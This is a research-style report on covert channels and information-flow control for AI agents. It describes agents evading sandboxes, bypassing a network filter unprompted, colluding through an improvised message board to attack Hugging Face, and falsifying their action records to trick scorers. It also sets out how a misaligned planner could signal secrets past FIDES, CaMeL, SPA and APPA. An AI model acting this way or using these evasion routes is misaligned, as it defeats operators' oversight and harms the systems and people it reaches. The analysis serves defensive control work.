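McLean proposed counting a program as a high input if it works out secrets from public data. An operator could treat a model's weights the same way, but then every output would be high from the first step, so the agent could never fetch a public page. It is more practical to keep confidential data out of the training set, or to use a model trained on such data only where its outputs can stay confidential.

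That precaution does not cover the model's own aims. For example, a willingness to cooperate with other agents against the operator is not in any file, and no label protects it. Two agents could signal this willingness to each other through their choice of public pages and still satisfy noninterference for every document the company owns, because noninterference would limit only what they could tell each other about the company's secrets.

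### A convention that nobody has to exchange

A signal is useless unless somebody can see it and knows what it means, so ordinary spies have to agree on a code in advance and may get caught doing so.

Agents that run on the same model may not need to agree on a signal in advance. Each can work out which page it would fetch to signal acceptance, and because they share the same weights, they may well choose the same page. The agents behind the Hugging Face hack could make arrangements on a message board, so they did not have to rely on an unspoken convention.

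The agreement does not have to be perfect. Suppose the sender and the receiver each decide independently what page A should mean, and each settles on "acceptance" 90% of the time. The receiver reads the bit correctly when they agree, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 by guessing.

Greater reliability requires more actions. If the sender repeats the bit with five different pairs of pages, and both agents work out a separate rule for each pair, a majority vote raises the receiver's accuracy to about 96%, but the sender has to make five requests to send one bit. If the agents use a single rule throughout, repetition doesn't help, because a misunderstanding about the rule makes the receiver misread the bit every time.

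Real agents might agree less often than this. The sender has the takeover file and a task in its context, while the receiver is probably doing something else, so they could arrive at different rules. The receiver also has to infer that there is a message to look for.

A human outsider with access to the same model might work out the code without a second agent. The outsider could give the model invented takeover files, half with each decision, and see which page it fetches. The outsider would need a good guess at the company's instructions, and the model would have to behave the same way in the imitation. Even so, an operator cannot assume that no one can read a code just because the agent never sent anyone the key.

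### Who may decide to release a secret

Systems that deliberately release some confidential information need to control who chooses what to release, as well as what may be released. Suppose a shop's policy allows it to log any four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. Someone who can choose the digits can log all sixteen over four purchases with the same card, without breaking the policy.

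Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to deal with this sort of abuse. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, apply it to programs. Attackers must not be able to affect what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who merely watches. Their first example has this form, where x and y are low and z is high:

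```
if x then y := declassify(z) else skip
```

An attacker could control whether the program releases anything by changing x, or what it releases by copying a different secret into z. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither. Myers and colleagues enforce this with integrity labels on data and code, and assume an attacker can replace untrusted code with any other code.

Costa and colleagues describe a policy for agents that amounts to a form of robust declassification. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. Without a separate confidentiality rule, the agent can still send out confidential data, but only from a trusted context, so they suggest that one can assume the release was intentional. This policy is reasonable protection against hijacking. If the model is misaligned, though, the release may well reflect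 the model's intention rather than the user's.

The policy misses this because the threat model of Costa and colleagues counts the language model as trusted. An operator who doubted the model could add its integrity to the label of every call:

trusted context ⊔ untrusted model = untrusted call

The policy would then block every consequential action, even if every document in the context was genuine. In Myers and colleagues' terms, the planner is untrusted code, and the analysis has to treat it as if an attacker had written it.

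Myers and colleagues found strict robustness too restrictive for many useful systems, so they also let a programmer "endorse" untrusted data, which means declaring that the program may treat it as trusted. They call the weaker guarantee qualified robustness, because it gives attackers limited influence over what the system releases. With an agent, a person who approves each request might do the endorsing, but couldn't tell why the model had picked a particular page. Strict robustness would require someone other than the model to decide whether the agent fetches a page and which one, as in Lampson's masking.

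## Have AI agents leaked or coordinated through such channels?

AI agents have passed messages to one another through covert channels when researchers asked them to, so models are able to use such channels. In July 2026, agents also coordinated a real attack through a service they had permission to use, although nobody had asked them to communicate. This shows that agents can use such a channel unprompted when it helps with a task. Neither case shows whether a model would use one to harm its operators.

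### OpenAI's containment tests

The communication across isolated tasks that OpenAI reported in October 2026 was between agents in separate virtual machines (simulated computers) on the same physical machine. The agents had no network link and no writable shared files, but they used resources the virtual machines shared, such as the processor and the storage hardware, to exchange test information that the researchers had planted. These are covert channels under the Dennings' division because the signal was in the state of shared equipment.

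Security researchers had already moved data between virtual machines this way, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* points out. The new finding was that AI agents could do it.

The test conditions favoured the agents. According to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese press account of the tests, OpenAI gave them its infrastructure's source code, configuration details and information about possible weaknesses. The agents worked in teams and could build on one another's discoveries. Their goals were to reach an outside server that OpenAI controlled, obtain resources from behind an internal security boundary, and exchange information with agents they should not have been able to reach. The tests took place in a monitored replica of the research environment, with checks that paused a run if it went too far.

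机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that in most of the communication tests the researchers also gave the agents a large hint, either by pointing them to a channel or by supplying a protocol for encoding and decoding messages. In one test the researchers provided only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents built a channel, agreed on a code and exchanged the information.

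That test is the best evidence of capability, because the agents had to do most of the engineering themselves. But the researchers had told them to communicate, so the test provides little evidence about what they would do unprompted. Neither Chinese account explains how the agents settled on a code, so the test doesn't show whether copies of a model can arrive at the same code independently.

Both accounts report that most of the channels were slow and hard to use, but neither gives a rate. Slowness would help protect a model's weights, but not necessarily a short secret such as an encryption key.

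The tests may have uncovered a more serious problem than slow channels. Huxiu reports that agents also found a way to break out of a virtual machine and run code on the host computer. In other tests, researchers gave agents control of the host from the start, and the agents obtained limited internet access through internal services. An agent that can do either has less need to signal through shared hardware. The agents found far fewer new flaws as testing went on, though OpenAI accepts that more capable models may find others.

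Tom's Hardware warns that a hijacked agent on a shared cloud server could in theory leak data through the same kind of channel, and that network monitoring would not detect the leak. The agent would need an accomplice on the same physical machine and would probably need to run its own programs. An agent that can only read files and fetch web pages, like the one in the takeover example, has much less control over the hardware.

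### An unprompted breach during a search task

OpenAI's tests came after an internal research model got around a network restriction without being asked to. On 20 September 2026, the model was doing an ordinary training task, identifying a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it exploited a gap in the environment's network filter and contacted a chatbot on the internet. Huxiu reports that the model asked the chatbot for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris".

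The exchange revealed nothing confidential, but it shows that a model may open an unauthorised route to the outside simply because a task is going badly, and that detecting such a route does not guarantee closing it. According to 机器之心, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for roughly two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

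### The July 2026 message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had a much faster way to communicate. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal service, and they turned that service into a message board.

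Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The idea was about two months old by then. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it to a training run on 12 May, when an agent could not get a file it needed. The agent guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They did this with the login details OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. Agents used flaws in the service only later, to reach the internet and gain administrator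 access.

An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and restricted what agents could request from it. On 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, agents found another way to leave messages.

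In Lampson's terms this was a storage channel. It differs from an implicit flow because the information was in the text that one agent wrote and another read. Anyone who inspected the service could have read it too, so investigators could count the messages and sort them by topic. They could not have done so if the agents had signalled only through their choice of ordinary packages.

Something closer to an implicit flow occurred before the board existed. Wijk and colleagues describe agents noticing traces of packages that agents in other sandboxes had fetched. Fetching packages was permitted, and nobody had left the traces as a message, but they revealed that other agents were running at the same time, which the isolation should have hidden.

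A smaller amount of evidence points to similar behaviour elsewhere. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages posted to a public German wiki over six weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The messages included test answers and ideas for getting around sandbox restrictions. They appeared under 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names, so the number of agents could be quite different. The wiki was also a storage channel, but a less private one because anyone on the internet could read it.

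### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI calls the July attack "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". The independent investigation broadly supports this. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway.

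According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but went ahead. The agents accepted the harm as a side effect but did not seek it.

Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as agents trying to pass their own tests. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results would help the others. Some acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little budget left. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help "peers". Such an inclination could matter more for future leaks than the wish to pass a particular test, because it could give an agent a reason to share information that doesn't help with its own task.

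At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset also showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. Whenever the agents wrote down a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

However, according to 机器之心, the UK's AI Security Institute cautioned that a model's written reasoning cannot by itself prove whether the stated reasons drove an action or justified it afterwards. The institute had studied a separate incident involving another company's model.

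The July behaviour was spontaneous in the sense that nobody asked for it, but OpenAI's training may have encouraged it. The research model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier message board was available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment.

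The evaluation conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and never intended to release the research model. The July figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a released agent working at a company would look for other agents to talk to. They do show that agents can find a channel and organise around it within hours. More than 50 had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages by the end of the first evening.

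### Leaks that nobody intends

Timing and size can also reveal a secret when no one is trying to send anything. Security researchers usually call this a side channel and reserve "covert channel" for cases in which a sender cooperates. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone monitoring a network could work out the topic of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. Chatbots commonly send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and arrival time of each piece.

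The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and generated 100 ways of asking about it. They put each question to a model 100 times and mixed these conversations with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and arrival times alone, and tested them on unseen phrasings. They repeated this for 28 models from major providers.

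The classifiers' scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), which leaked less. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic, but timing also carried information. For GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, a classifier that used only timing scored 84%, compared with 91% for one that used only sizes.

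McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection is uncertain because even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 background questions could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 3,900, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the eavesdropper would catch the one real case at most a fifth of the time, so most of the people flagged would be innocent.

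The experiment also did not test whether an eavesdropper could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax fraud, because the background questions covered topics as varied as rainbows and coding courses. Real conversations usually include more than one question, which might make them easier or harder to classify.

The average number of bits leaked is a poor guide to the danger here. When one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, learning for certain whether a given conversation is about it provides only 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. But the same leak would expose a dissident whose conversation was the exception.

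McDonald and Bar Or review related leaks found by other researchers. Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to reconstruct plausible versions of a chatbot's replies. Zhang and colleagues inferred properties of a request, such as the language a model was translating into, from how long the whole response took. Carlini and Nasr exploited small variations in speed that occur because some text is easier for a model to generate. McDonald and Bar Or tried three countermeasures against their own attack, and each reduced the leak without eliminating it.

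All these attacks worked on models that were behaving normally. A misaligned model could deliberately leak more than these passive eavesdroppers recovered, because it chooses its own words and so has some control over the length and pattern of its reply.

### Leakage through the choice of tool alone

None of these studies measured how many bits an agent leaks through its choice of tool alone, so they provide no rate to compare with the upper limits derived by counting. OpenAI's October tests used shared hardware, the July agents exchanged text, and McDonald and Bar Or studied chatbot replies.

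The measurement would not be difficult in principle. A researcher could give an agent a random secret bit and an ordinary task, then show a second copy of the model only the names of the tools the agent used and ask it to guess the bit. If the second copy guessed correctly 82% of the time and was equally likely to be wrong about either value, each task would carry about 0.32 bits.

An experiment that instructs the agent to signal would measure how well it can do so. Without that instruction, the experiment would measure how much the agent's normal behaviour reveals. Finding a leak in that case would not show that the agent intended it, because honest agents also choose tools based on what they have read.

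## What do current agent systems with information-flow control guarantee?

Most agent systems with information-flow control guarantee that confidential data will not reach an unauthorised reader inside the arguments of a tool call. Their designers mainly wanted to stop outsiders from hijacking agents, so they usually trust the model that chooses the calls. Some systems also restrict which calls the model may make after it has read a secret, which would stop at least the simplest form of the leak in the takeover example. None of the five systems compared here prevents leaks through timing.

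### How FIDES labels a tool call

FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. Every message in the agent's conversation carries a label with two parts: a list of the people who may read it, and a mark of "trusted" or "untrusted". One turn of the loop works like this:

1. A tool returns a result, with a label that depends on the data it read.
2. The software adds the result to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.
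3. The model reads the conversation and requests a tool call. The request takes the context label.
4. A policy engine compares the labels on the request with the policy for that tool. The software runs the tool only if they comply.
5. The new result takes the join of the request's labels and the labels of any data the tool may have read.

A request has one label for the choice of tool and a separate label for each argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the two main policies in terms of these labels:

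| Policy | The call may go ahead if |
|---|---|
| Trusted action | The agent chose the tool, and any arguments that need to be trusted, in a trusted context |
| Permitted flow | Everyone who will receive the data is on its list of readers |

The first policy, trusted action, is described earlier and guards against hijacking. The second limits the damage if a planted instruction affects a call, because the data can still go only to people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues require consequential tools to satisfy the first policy, but let tools that send data out satisfy either one.

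The permitted-flow policy in FIDES checks only the label on the data being sent. FIDES also records how confidential the context was when the model chose the tool, but the policy does not use that record.

### Hidden results and closed questions

If the software put every result into the conversation, the first untrusted email would make the context untrusted, and the agent could not take any consequential action afterwards. FIDES therefore hides any result that would raise the context label. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool.

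Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent's planner requests the emails and receives the name of a variable. It asks a second, isolated model with no tools to summarise the contents, and receives the name of another variable. It then asks to send the contents of the second variable to the colleague. An instruction planted in one of the emails might spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient, because the planner never reads the instruction.

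In other tasks the next step depends on the data. For example, the agent might need to create a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The planner can either open the variable, which raises the context label from then on, or ask the isolated model a question and restrict the form of the answer. The software enforces the restriction by letting the model generate only text that fits the required format.

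FIDES adds the answer's type to its label. The types are in order of how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can be more lenient with a yes-or-no answer, which reveals at most one bit. But the type doesn't record how many answers have been combined. The join of two yes-or-no types is still the yes-or-no type, just as high ⊔ high = high. A planner could ask 128 questions, one for each bit of an encryption key, and the combined answers would have the same type as a single answer. A policy that allowed a call after one answer would also allow it after all 128, so an operator would need a separate counter. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks did not need them.

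Hidden variables also matter in the takeover example. Suppose the agent starts by searching the public web. The results are public but untrusted, so FIDES stores the addresses of page A and page B in variables. The agent then opens the takeover file, which makes the context confidential. The context remains trusted, because the file is a genuine company document. Whether the agent can now signal the board's decision depends on the policy and on where the address comes from:

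| Policy for fetching a page | Model writes the address itself | Model picks a stored address |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted flow | Refused | Allowed |
| Either policy is enough | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permitted flow, applied to the choice of tool as well | Refused | Refused |

When the model writes an address itself, the address gets the label of the model's context, so the permitted-flow policy blocks the request even though the page is public. A stored address keeps its own public label, so the policy allows the request, even though the choice between the two addresses reveals the decision.

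In the second row, the policy allows any request the model writes as long as the context is trusted. A misaligned agent could send out the text of the file, so it would not need to signal. The third row is a possible change to the policy. It would require no new tracking because FIDES already labels the choice of tool, but it would prevent the agent from fetching any public page after opening the file.

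### What explicit secrecy promises

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let σ be the planner's state, which includes the conversation so far, and let m be the latest message. Let d be the datastore, meaning everything the tools can read or change. The function g describes the combined change that tool calls make to the datastore as the agent runs. Asking the model what to do next doesn't change the datastore, so only tool calls contribute to g.

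An agent that starts with σ and m satisfies explicit secrecy if the following holds for every run. Let d₁ be the datastore at the start of the run and g the change the run makes. Then, for every other datastore d₂:

if d₁ =L d₂, then g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

The function g is the same on both sides. The definition applies the steps that the agent ran with one secret to a datastore that holds another secret. It does not cover whether the agent would have chosen those steps if it had read the other secret.

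In the takeover example, the high part of the datastore is the file and the low part is the websites' log of requests. One run fetches page A and the other fetches page B:

| Steps applied | Log if the file holds 1 | Log if the file holds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read file, fetch page A | Page A | Page A |
| Read file, fetch page B | Page B | Page B |

Explicit secrecy requires the two entries within each row to match. They do, so the agent passes. Noninterference requires the agent's actual action to be the same in both rows, but it is page A in the first and page B in the second, so the agent fails.

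Costa and colleagues also give an equivalent version, in which an observer who knows which steps the agent ran must not be able to rule out any secret by looking at the results. This does little to protect the company in the takeover example, because the steps themselves reveal the decision.

Read literally, the 2025 definition permits even more than this. An agent that reads the file and then writes the secret bit into a web address still satisfies the definition, although most people would call this copying. The bit reaches the address through the conversation, which belongs to σ and m rather than to the datastore. Once the model has written the address, the tool call adds that same address to the log whatever the datastore contains. The definition rules out only copying that happens inside the tools, for example by a tool that posts a stored file to a website. FIDES itself protects against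 more than its theorem guarantees here, because an address written in a confidential context fails the permitted-flow policy.

Costa and colleagues guarantee only explicit secrecy because noninterference would effectively forbid publicly visible calls once the agent might have read a secret. They call this a practical trade-off and note that TaintDroid and web browsers have made the same one. Those precedents only weakly support the trade-off when the model may be misaligned.

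A later version of the paper claims noninterference for integrity, but still only explicit secrecy for confidentiality. This difference makes sense because an agent can often work without reading untrusted text directly, so it can still do many tasks under a ban on consequential actions in untrusted contexts. But an agent that has to reason about a secret must have that secret in its context.

### How well FIDES worked in tests

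Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. AgentDojo also plants instructions in the data that agents read, to test whether attackers can hijack them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 of these attacks succeeded against a basic agent without policies. Without its policies, FIDES still allowed 21, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions in it. With the policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies deliberately allowed.

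The policies also prevented the agents from completing many ordinary tasks. This table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent with policies. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies rarely hindered the basic agent and GPT-4o often failed to use variables properly. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points.

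All the attacks in AgentDojo come from outsiders. No test gave the model a secret and a reason to signal it, so the zero in the security results provides no evidence about a misaligned planner. The researchers also hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) does not use AgentDojo because frontier models now resist its planted instructions even without a defence.

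Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make information-flow control look worse than it is. A system with policies has to complete each task without help, while an undefended agent gets credit for actions that a person would have to approve in real use. They propose counting the approvals an agent needs. Basic label tracking reduced that number on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

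Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, sees the labels and policies and plans around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document, so if a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues decided not to let users declassify a document in the same way, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

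Requiring fewer approvals is useful if it keeps people attentive to the ones that remain. But Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the planner's model is trustworthy. A misaligned planner with access to all the labels and policies could use them to find the releases that no human would review.

### CaMeL: plans written as code

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. As *SPA* explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. While the program runs, a second model, which has no tools, interprets documents and other untrusted data. The first model never receives the values the program produces, so text in a document cannot make it change the plan.

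An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a policy for that tool. Such policies can be more precise than comparing labels, but *SPA* points out that security then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

A planner in CaMeL could still produce the takeover leak by writing it into the program:

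```
text := read(takeover file)
answer := ask second model whether text reports an acceptance
if answer then fetch(page A) else fetch(page B)
```

The addresses of both pages are constants, so their records contain nothing confidential. In CaMeL's normal mode, the interpreter tracks only the data that goes into a value, so both requests pass. In strict mode, it also treats everything inside a branch or loop as dependent on the condition that controls it. The request for page A then depends on the takeover file, and a policy can block it. This is the program-counter label described earlier, and it works here because the plan is ordinary code.

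Writing the plan first also makes signalling harder for a misaligned planner, which must choose its signalling rule before anyone has read the secret and put that rule in a program that a reviewer can inspect. In FIDES, the planner can open the file and then invent a rule. CaMeL's approach rules out some useful tasks, however, because its planner cannot adapt to what the program finds. Kolluri and colleagues report that the policies in FIDES and CaMeL lower completion rates on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

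Even in strict mode, exceptions and timing can still reveal secrets, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. The retry loop that Garby and colleagues criticised worsens leaks through stopped runs.

### Which systems label the choice of action?

RTBAS, SPA and APPA all label the choice of action as well as its arguments, but they get the label in different ways.

In RTBAS, a screener selects the parts of the conversation that the next call needs, and the system masks the rest. It joins the labels of the selected parts and checks the result against the policy for whichever tool the model picks. Zhong and colleagues compare the joined label to the program-counter label in ordinary information-flow analysis. If the takeover file is left unmasked, the joined label is confidential, and a request for either page goes to the user for confirmation.

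They say a mistake by the screener cannot compromise security, because the planner never sees the parts that the screener left out. That is true of the planner's next decision, but the screener itself has read the file, and an observer may learn something from what it decides. Suppose the screener treats the file as relevant only when the board has accepted. After a refusal, the system hides the file and fetches a public page straight away, whereas after an acceptance it stops and asks the user. Someone who sees whether the request for the page arrives can learn the board's decision. An honest screener might cause this leak by accident, for example if the file calls for more work after an acceptance. The type systems avoid the problem by checking both branches before the program runs.

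*SPA* applies that older method to agents. For each user query, the planner writes one complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, a checker goes through the plan, including both branches of every condition, using a program-counter label. In the takeover plan, both requests fail the check because they sit inside a branch on confidential data. The system rejects the plan before anyone opens the file, so the rejection reveals nothing about the board's decision.

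The planner gets no second chance. *SPA* does not tell it why a plan failed or let it revise the plan, so a bad planner cannot keep adjusting its plan until one passes. A run can still fail part-way, however, and the system stops the query when it does. Consider a plan of this form:

```
if the board accepted then read a field that does not exist
fetch(page A)
```

Both lines can pass the check because the first contacts nobody outside and the second comes after the branch has ended. But if the board accepted, the missing field stops the run, and the request for page A never arrives. A planner could instead delay the request by putting a lot of work for the isolated model inside the branch. The paper's threat model excludes alignment failures and low-level side channels.

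With GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, information-flow control reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. It reduced the success rate of attacks only from 0.4% to zero, because planning before reading had already stopped nearly all of them. Most of the rejected plans broke the integrity rules, typically by passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. The figures therefore don't show how much labeling the choice of action for confidentiality alone would reduce task completion.

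APPA takes the simplest approach, combining the labels of everything the agent has read and applying the result to every later call, whatever the arguments. Once the agent has opened the takeover file, APPA accepts neither page as a destination, whether the model wrote the address or picked a stored one.

APPA also accounts for the data a call is about to read. In one test scenario, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. The agent's label is still public before the call, so a check of that label alone would allow the email. APPA adds the ledger's label in advance and blocks the call. After a call runs, APPA checks what the tool actually returned before passing the result to the model.

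A rule this strict would soon leave the agent unable to take any public action, so APPA offers ways to recover. A person or an automated reviewer can approve one exact call. The agent can also start a child branch, a temporary copy of itself, to read a document and report back in a fixed format. If the operator has authorised that format for release, the parent keeps its old label. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even a choice from a fixed list is a low-bandwidth channel.

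The child can also affect the parent without reporting anything. APPA keeps separate labels for each branch, but all branches share a log of completed actions, and some tools may run only after another action is in the log. Suppose the parent may publish a notice only after somebody has scheduled an internal meeting. A child that has read the takeover file could choose to schedule the meeting only if the board accepted. The parent's label would stay public, but its ability to publish the notice would depend on the board's decision. An operator could prevent this by labelling the log entries too, but the system would then block more calls.

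Of the five designs, only APPA treats the model as untrusted. The APPA paper proves that a model cannot forge an approval, or make a policy-violating call without an approval that covers it. The paper describes this as a guarantee of authorised and audited release, not noninterference in general. Covert channels from a malicious model are outside its scope.

| System | Guarantee | Choice of action | Timing | Model that plans |
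|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy | Has a label, but permitted flow ignores it | Outside the model | Trusted |
| CaMeL | Each call meets its tool's policy | Covered only in strict mode | Acknowledged, still open | Trusted |
| RTBAS | Calls outside the policy need the user's confirmation | Covered, if the screener's own decision reveals nothing | Assumes the attacker knows nothing about it | Trusted |
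| SPA | Every step passes a check before the plan runs | Covered by a program-counter label | Not covered | Alignment failures excluded |
| APPA | No release outside the policy without a recorded approval | Covered by the label of everything read | Out of scope | Untrusted |

In tests with three 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash), APPA completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and model. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the child branches, completion on their office benchmark with Luna dropped to 56.5%. Much of the agent's usefulness therefore depends on a feature that can also carry small leaks. The runs covered only 44 task designs, and the attacks again involved planted instructions, not models looking for ways to signal.

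### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft began building FIDES into its developer tools in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. Developers have to switch this version on, and it doesn't yet cover every tool.

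In Agent Framework, a developer can mark a tool as suitable only for public data. The software compares that mark with the label of everything the model has read in the run. If the page-fetching tool had this mark, the agent could not fetch page A or page B after opening the takeover file, wherever the address came from. FIDES's permitted-flow policy lacks this restriction on the choice of tool. Costa and colleagues thought it too severe as a general rule, but a developer can apply it to individual tools. The developer can also let the user override a refusal, and the user then sees which tool and label caused it.

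The policies Microsoft describes are more lenient. For GitHub, Microsoft labels public repositories as public and untrusted, and private ones as private and trusted. The policy stops an agent from posting publicly if its context is both private and untrusted. This blocks a known attack in which someone files a public bug report asking the agent to copy code from a private repository. But an agent that has read only private repositories has a private, trusted context, so the rule as Microsoft describes it would not stop it from publicly posting what it had read.

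A sample policy for the messaging service Teams has the same weakness. If the context is trusted, the policy lets the agent send the message without comparing the channel's members with the list of permitted readers. If the context is untrusted, the policy makes that comparison and prompts the user when a member is not on the list.

Microsoft's own rule of thumb is to assume that a model's mistake or a planted instruction could cause anything the agent is able to do for a user, which suggests a stricter policy. The same assumption would cover a misaligned model, but only if the policy also checked messages the agent wrote in a trusted context.

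The data also has to be labelled. Microsoft warns that Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that opens the takeover file, the context would stay public, and the agent could fetch either page or send the file's contents through a tool marked for public data. Microsoft has asked developers whether data from unlabelled tools should count as untrusted by default. That change would help against hijacking, but the file would still count as public unless the confidentiality default changed too.

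## Can an audit detect that a secret influenced an action?

An audit can detect that a secret influenced an action if the effect is large and the auditor can rerun the agent with a different secret. It cannot prove that the secret had no influence. Most published tools look for outsiders hijacking an agent, and hijacking leaves different evidence than a model's own attempt to hide a signal.

### Rerunning the agent with a different secret

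Noninterference compares two runs. An auditor who has the log of only one can run a counterfactual test, which means replacing the suspect input, rerunning the agent, and checking whether it still makes the same call. In the takeover example, the auditor would return the agent to the point just before it opened the file, change the board's decision from acceptance to refusal, and let the agent continue. If the agent always fetches page A after an acceptance and page B after a refusal, the auditor will see this within a few replays.

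Auditing an agent that samples its actions takes many more replays. The biased agent described earlier fetches page A 60% of the time after an acceptance and 50% of the time after a refusal. With ten replays of each version, there is about a 41% chance that page A comes up no more often after an acceptance than after a refusal. The table shows how many replays give an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate.

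| Page A after refusal | Page A after acceptance | Replays of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | About 20 |
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,600 |
| 50% | 51% | About 39,000 |

The auditor needs far fewer replays if both versions can use the same random numbers. Suppose the software picks page A whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of page A. If that probability is 0.5 in one version and 0.6 in the other, the versions differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens in 10% of pairs, so 29 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. The method works less well if the agent writes a long text before choosing, because the two versions soon apply the same random numbers to different words.

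No finite number of replays can prove that the difference is zero. If 390 replays of each version produce page A equally often, the auditor can conclude only that the true difference is probably below about 7 percentage points. A difference of that size would leak about 0.0035 bits per run, which could matter if the agent faces the same choice hundreds of times. But almost any change to the context shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so enough replays would probably find some dependence in an honest agent too. Estimating the size of the dependence is therefore more useful than testing whether it exists.

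### Choosing what to replace

Removing the file may not show whether it influenced the agent. Suppose the agent fetches page B after a refusal and page A in every other case, including when there is no file. After an acceptance, the agent fetches page A with or without the file, even though its choice reveals the decision.

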